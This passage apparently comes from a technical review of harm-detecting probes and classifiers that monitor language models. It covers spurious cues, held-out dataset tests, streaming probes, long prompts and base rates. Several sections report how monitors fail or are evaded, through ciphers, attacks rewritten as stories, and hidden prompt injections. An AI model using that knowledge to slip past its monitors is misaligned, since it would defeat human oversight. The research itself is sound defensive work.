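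Mediation analysis can also mislead when components are redundant or interact, even when the measurements are sound. If two components can each carry the full signal, replacing either one alone gives an indirect effect of zero. If components interact, their separate effects can add up to more or less than the total effect. The results are easier to interpret when the researcher tests a specific route, as Weng and colleagues did by restoring later MLPs after patching attention.

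### What each claim requires

The experiments support claims of different strength, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim about one layer and token | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Harmfulness is readable | A classifier separates harmful from harmless prompts from sources not used to fit it, after controls for topic, wording and punctuation |
| Harmfulness is represented | Changing the signal also changes other behaviour that depends on harm, in the way its meaning predicts |
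| The signal influences refusal | Changing the signal within its natural range changes how often the model refuses, and equally large random changes do not |
| The signal decides refusal | Setting the signal to a harmful or harmless value determines whether the model refuses, whatever the rest of the activations contain |

A probe can show without any intervention that harmfulness is readable from a model's activations, but showing that the model represents harmfulness requires an intervention, because the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies harm. The evidence must also include more than a change in refusals, such as the changed answers in the reply-inversion test.

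A model could represent harmfulness but use that representation only to add a warning, so its influence on refusal needs separate evidence. The best test would combine several interventions. Adding a small amount of the harmfulness direction to the activations should raise refusals, and removing the signal along with any redundant copies should lower them. Patching activations from a harmful request into a matched harmless one should also raise refusals, and the reverse patch should lower them. The test should measure refusals in the model's replies, since a change in a projection or in next-token probabilities may not alter what the model writes.

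To show that a signal decides refusal, researchers would also have to hold it fixed while changing everything else, and find that the outcome stays the same. One clear exception refutes the claim for a given layer. The fake news request is such an exception for layer 16 of the layer-skipping Llama, because the model refused in one run and complied in the other even though the harmfulness reading was exactly the same in both.

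## Whether the readings hold on new prompts

Even the weakest of these claims, that harmfulness can be read from a model's activations, needs to be tested on prompts unlike those used to fit the classifier. A deployed monitor constantly has to classify such prompts, because users write prompts that no training set contains. Probes that score almost perfectly on held-out prompts from their own datasets often do much worse on other datasets, because they have learned a feature that merely correlated with harm in the training data.

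### What a probe can learn instead of harm

Fitting a probe finds whatever difference best separates the two groups of training prompts, which may not be harmfulness. Harmful prompts might contain words such as "bomb", or be commands while the harmless ones are questions. The two groups might also end in different punctuation, as in the datasets that Llorente-Saguer corrected. Datasets also differ in format and typical length, so if one is entirely harmful and another entirely harmless, a probe can get every label right by detecting which dataset a prompt came from.

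Held-out prompts from the same datasets share these quirks, so testing on them won't reveal the problem.

Four controls can expose such faults:

| Control | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | A procedure that produces good scores from meaningless labels | Any real difference in wording between the groups |
| Word-count baseline | A test that vocabulary alone is enough to pass | Whether the probe actually relies on vocabulary |
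| Matched wording | Reliance on the cues that the matching makes equal | Reliance on cues that still differ |
| Leaving out a whole dataset | Reliance on the traits of particular datasets | Reliance on cues that all the datasets share |

For the first control, the researcher shuffles the labels and repeats the entire procedure. The AUROC should then be about 0.5. A much higher value might mean the researcher scored the probe on its own training prompts, or picked the best of many layers using the test set. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and words such as "bomb", so a probe that only detects vocabulary will pass this control.

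McKenzie and colleagues used word counts both to check their data and to clean it. They removed synthetic training examples that a word-count classifier could label from words such as "minor" or "trivial". Their probe still classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and the classification changed when they deleted "emergency".

### Sanitised prompts and alarming words

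Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, applied several of these controls to probes on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Following earlier work, they used the last layer's activation at the last token. Their classifier was a support vector machine, which fits the boundary with the widest margin between two groups. They trained it on harmless Alpaca prompts and one of two harmful datasets, then tested it on datasets not used in training. Each cell gives the range of accuracy across the seven models.

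| Harmful training set | Held-out prompts, same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

With ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful training set, the probes for four of the seven models flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of either harmful dataset, so at that fixed threshold they did worse than flagging prompts at random. A shift in the scores of all prompts can lower accuracy at a fixed threshold while harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones, but such a shift can't fully explain these results.

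Grammatical form may explain this. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, whereas Alpaca and AdvBench contain instructions. A probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca could learn to label questions harmful and instructions harmless, and would then label most of AdvBench harmless.

To find out whether the original test required anything more than vocabulary, Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier on the same prompts. It never uses a language model. It adds up evidence from each word, or each sequence of two or three words:

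$$\log \frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{prompt})} = \log \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} + \sum_w n_w \log \frac{P(w \mid \text{harmful})}{P(w \mid \text{harmless})}.$$

Here $n_w$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in the prompt. A word ten times as common in harmful prompts as in harmless ones adds 2.3 to the total each time it occurs. Counting words gave an accuracy of 84% to 100%, and above 95% for most pairs of datasets, compared with at least 98% for the probes. The comparison used only held-out prompts from the training datasets, so it shows that the test was easy to pass by counting words, but not that the probes passed it that way.

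The next experiment kept the form of the harmful prompts but changed their content. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace dangerous terms with harmless ones, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They tested three models and four harmful datasets, with either Alpaca or Dolly as the harmless training set. The probes flagged at least 98.6% of the original prompts as harmful, but they also flagged 63–92% of the sanitised ones.

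When GPT-4o then paraphrased the sanitised AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. This suggests that the probes were reacting to the prompts' original phrasing. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts in the same way would test whether a change of style alone could stop the probes from detecting harm.

The sanitised prompts are an imperfect control because the model might process some of them as misspelled harmful requests. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that look or sound like the original words, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. This could inflate the error rates, but it probably can't account for rates as high as 92%.

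Wang and colleagues also tested the safe prompts in XSTest, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40–80% of them as harmful, so they reacted to alarming words as well as to phrasing.

Changing the layer, model type or classifier helped little. On AdvBench, detection was between 23% and 46% across the first, middle and last layers of the three models compared. Base and instruction-tuned models gave similar results. With Gemma-3-4B, logistic regression and a small neural network also classified only about 23–30% of sanitised prompts correctly.

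The same models did far better when asked directly whether a prompt was safe. They classified 96.5–99.8% of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts correctly, and at least 99.8% of Alpaca and Dolly prompts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness but that the probes don't capture it. The reported direct-question results don't cover the sanitised prompts or XSTest, so we don't know whether the models would also have made mistakes on those.

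The experiments give good evidence that these probes learned form and vocabulary. They are weaker evidence about probing in general, because the training data contained no harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones. A direction for phrasing therefore fitted the labels as well as a direction for harm would have.

### Harmful and harmless prompts with matched wording

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) used prompts whose form gives little indication of whether they are harmful. They combined hand-written sentence templates with pairs of harmful and harmless actions of similar length, so that both groups contained the same kinds of sentence. A classifier limited to surface features had an AUROC of 0.54 on these prompts, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

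The main model was Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model. It carries information forward in a running state, updated at each token, instead of using attention. A linear probe on the output of the component that maintains this state had an AUROC of 0.99, and a probe on the quantity that controls how much each token changes the state reached 0.95. These activations therefore contain information about harm that the surface classifier could not use.

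The probe could beat the surface classifier by detecting words with dangerous associations, so the result doesn't show that the probe detects the meaning of the request as a whole. The two actions in a pair must differ in some words. A model has learned from pretraining that "poison" and "venom" have related meanings, while a classifier based on surface features may have no way to connect them.

Performance also fell when the topic changed. When the hardest XSTest category was left out of training, the probe's AUROC on that category was 0.78. Bosco and Srinivasan compared this with a probe from another model, which they transferred by rotating one model's activation space to line up with the other's. That probe scored 0.75. When they fitted the rotation to activations from mismatched prompts, a control similar to shuffling labels, its AUROC was 0.33. The transfer therefore depended on the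 two models representing the same prompts in similar ways.

The two studies differ in their models, activations and scoring, but their training data seem to matter most. Wang and colleagues trained on groups that differed in both form and content, then separated form from content at test time. Bosco and Srinivasan trained their detector on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts worded to sound harmful, and added jailbreak wrappers to both groups. Activations can contain information about both form and harm, and the training data determine which a probe uses. To test this directly, researchers could train a separate probe on each kind of data, using the same model and activations, then compare the probes on the same sanitised and matched prompts.

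### Leaving out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how much difference a wider range of training data makes. Fomin assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them labelled malicious. Besides harmful content, this label covers jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails, tool results or other data that the model processes.

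Fomin merged two closely related datasets, leaving 17 for the main test. He trained a logistic regression probe on 16 of them, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until he had left out each dataset once. For comparison, he used ordinary cross-validation, which splits prompts at random so that every dataset appears in both training and testing.

| Model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, dataset left out |
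|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so with a random split a probe can get many labels right by identifying the source. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the last layer's activation 89.1% of the time. But accuracy also dropped sharply on some mixed datasets. On one half-malicious dataset, Llama's accuracy fell from 94.5% on the official test set to 69.1% when Fomin left the dataset out of training. On another, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The two figures for each dataset come from different samples of its prompts, so small gaps are uncertain.

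Part of the drop in AUROC may come from pooling scores across probes. A dataset with only malicious prompts has no AUROC of its own, so Fomin pooled the scores of 17 separately trained probes. If one probe gives systematically higher scores than another, the pooled ranking gets worse even if each probe ranks prompts well by itself. A monitor with one fixed threshold would have a related problem, because the same score would not mean the same thing for every source.

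Fomin and Wang and colleagues both tested the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B on prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench and Dolly:

| Prompts | One harmful training dataset (Wang and colleagues) | 16 training datasets (Fomin) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, detected | 15.2% or 41.7% | 90.8% |
| HarmBench, detected | 7.5% or 29.0% | 42.8% |
| Dolly, wrongly flagged | 5.8% or 14.0% | 0.4% |

The two percentages in the middle column correspond to the two harmful training sets. Training on more datasets probably accounts for most of the improvement, although the classifiers and token positions also differed. HarmBench detection remained poor even with the more varied training data.

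Detection rates also depend on which token is used. When Fomin switched from the last token of the user's message to the last template token, detection rose from 43% to 65% on HarmBench but fell from 71% to 29% on a dataset of email attacks. The choice of model can matter even more. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B trained without the dataset of attacks on tool-using agents detected 98.9% of those attacks, while one on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

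To look for features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin trained a probe on sparse autoencoder features. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ with all datasets included, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight with dataset $i$ left out, then its retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A feature whose weight falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when one dataset is missing has a retention of 0.25. If retention below 0.5 counts as depending on a single dataset, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features in Llama did so, as did 44% in Gemma. Llama's share ranged from 14% to 56% as the cutoff moved from 0.3 to 0.7, so no single percentage is very informative on its own. Removing the 14 Llama features below the 0.5 cutoff hardly changed the AUROC because other features carried similar information.

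Removing information about which dataset a prompt came from didn't help either. Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, which lowered average accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 percentage points, compared with 0.02 points for random removals of the same size. Detection rose by 21.4 points on the email attacks but fell by 34.4 on the agent attacks. The directions that identify a dataset evidently overlap with those that identify an attack. This makes sense for an entirely malicious dataset, since its type of attack helps distinguish it from other datasets. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

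### Technical vocabulary in streaming probes

A streaming probe scores each token as it arrives, so it can stop a reply partway through. The training label, however, usually applies to the whole conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on screening conversations with Claude, uses a sliding window to connect the two. If $z_t$ is the probe's score at token $t$, the window score is the average over the last 16 tokens:

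$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

Training gives the most weight to the highest-scoring windows. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that this encourages a probe to react to a few technical terms. The problem is serious for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, where experts use the same vocabulary as attackers. One false alarm came from a novelist who wanted a name for an imaginary disease and suggested "Neo-Ebola".

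Their remedy changes the training in two ways. It averages the eight highest window scores instead of concentrating on the very highest. It also penalises variation among the high-scoring windows of harmless conversations:

$$\frac{\sum_t p_t\,(\bar{z}_t - \mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}, \qquad p_t = \sigma(\bar{z}_t/2),$$

where $\mu$ is the average window score weighted by $p_t$. The penalty discourages isolated spikes. The researchers applied it only to harmless conversations, because harmful content can legitimately appear in separate places.

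He et al. describe the first change as requiring several windows to support a decision, but those windows may all reflect the same piece of evidence, because neighbouring windows overlap and one token can belong to as many as 16 of them. If one token scores 32 and every other token scores zero, all 16 windows containing that token score 2, and the average of the top eight is also 2.

The main measure is log-space AUROC, which covers false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives the lowest rates more weight than ordinary AUROC does. A perfect classifier scores 100 and random guessing scores about 2. On biological test sets with Llama-3.1-8B, the original sliding-window method scored 65.35. Averaging the top eight windows raised this to 78.83, and adding the variation penalty raised it to 82.15. On chemical test sets, the two changes together raised the score only from 78.93 to 81.68, a gain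 of 2.75 points, which is close to the new score's standard deviation of 2.56.

In the most direct test of the vocabulary problem, He and colleagues generated 448 plainly innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and requests to correct a typo, that contained terms associated with biological weapons. Every probe and a fine-tuned language model did worse on these prompts than on the ordinary biological test sets. The remedy helped only modestly, improving ordinary AUROC over the original method by 1.53 percentage points in Llama and 2.66 in Qwen3-8B. It still raised false alarms when players asked for advice on a game in which they spread a virus. The remedy's large gains on the other biological tests must therefore come partly from something other than solving the vocabulary problem.

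### Changes of length and domain

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests probes that detect cyberattack requests on very long prompts. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts. They made the long harmful prompts by inserting harmful requests into collections of computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
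|---|---|---|---|
| Average of linear scores | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0% |
| Attention-trained, using maximum scores | 8.35% | 0% | 43.97% |
| Attention within sliding windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

Averaging the token scores fails because harmless tokens can far outnumber the harmful ones. If 50 harmful tokens score 5 and the other 899,950 score −1, the average is still almost exactly −1. Taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, since each extra token is another chance for a false spike. If each of 900,000 positions independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a false spike, about 59% of harmless prompts would contain at least one.

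The windowed probe averages scores over ten-token windows and takes the highest average, which avoids both problems fairly well. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. Solving the length problem doesn't solve others. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* also reports that the windowed probe missed 26.25% of attacks that developed over several turns and flagged 11.48% of similar conversations that stayed harmless.

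Deliberately disguising text lowered detection further. When another model rewrote short attacks as stories, the windowed probe's detection rate fell from 91% to 58%. He et al. found that encoding text with simple ciphers reduced their probe's AUROC from 0.999 to between 0.61 and 0.64 in a model that had not learned the ciphers.

McKenzie and colleagues tested how well probes work in new domains by training them on synthetic conversations and testing them on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental health discussions and tool use. The mean AUROC was above 0.91, but the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate. The best language model they tested as a monitor detected 55%. As few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probes substantially.

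Averages over datasets hide large differences between them. He et al. trained the same type of attention probe on Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on the same six datasets. Its log-space AUROC was 98.23 on medical dialogues but 27.94 on a multilingual collection of prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. The medical set has only 86 examples, so its score is imprecise, but sampling error can't explain a 70-point gap.

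The choice of harmless prompts can affect a probe's score as much as the choice of harmful ones. He and colleagues tested chemical probes on the same 895 harmful examples paired with different harmless sets. The original sliding-window probe on Llama scored 63.88 against harmless chemistry questions from real users but 99.84 against university and school exam questions, so a developer who tested only on exam questions would conclude that it was nearly perfect.

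### When harmful prompts are rare

Even a probe that keeps its accuracy on new prompts can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it detects 80% of harmful prompts and flags 1% of harmless ones, and one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. Among 100,000 prompts, 100 are harmful and the probe flags 80 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless prompts. Only 80 of the 1,079 flagged prompts, or about 7%, are harmful.

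In general, if $\pi$ is the share of prompts that are harmful, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful is

$$\frac{\text{TPR} \cdot \pi}{\text{TPR} \cdot \pi + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \pi)}.$$

If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 80% of harmful prompts with a false positive rate of 1%, about 7% of the prompts it flags will be harmful. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% while still detecting 80% would raise this share to 44%. If the false positive rate stayed at 1% but only one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, the share would fall to 0.8%. AUROC doesn't depend on how common harmful prompts are, so a developer can't use it alone to predict the number of false alarms.

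A second classifier can remove many of these false alarms if its mistakes differ from the probe's. Suppose it checks the 1,079 flagged prompts and also flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 72 harmful prompts and about 10 harmless ones, so 88% of the remaining alarms are correct. But if the same technical terms mislead both classifiers and the second flags half of the harmless prompts, only about 13% of the remaining alarms are correct.

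*Constitutional Classifiers++* tested how much such mistakes overlap, using systems calibrated to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real user chats. The errors of a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and a separate classifier were more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with a separate classifier made the system harder to jailbreak.
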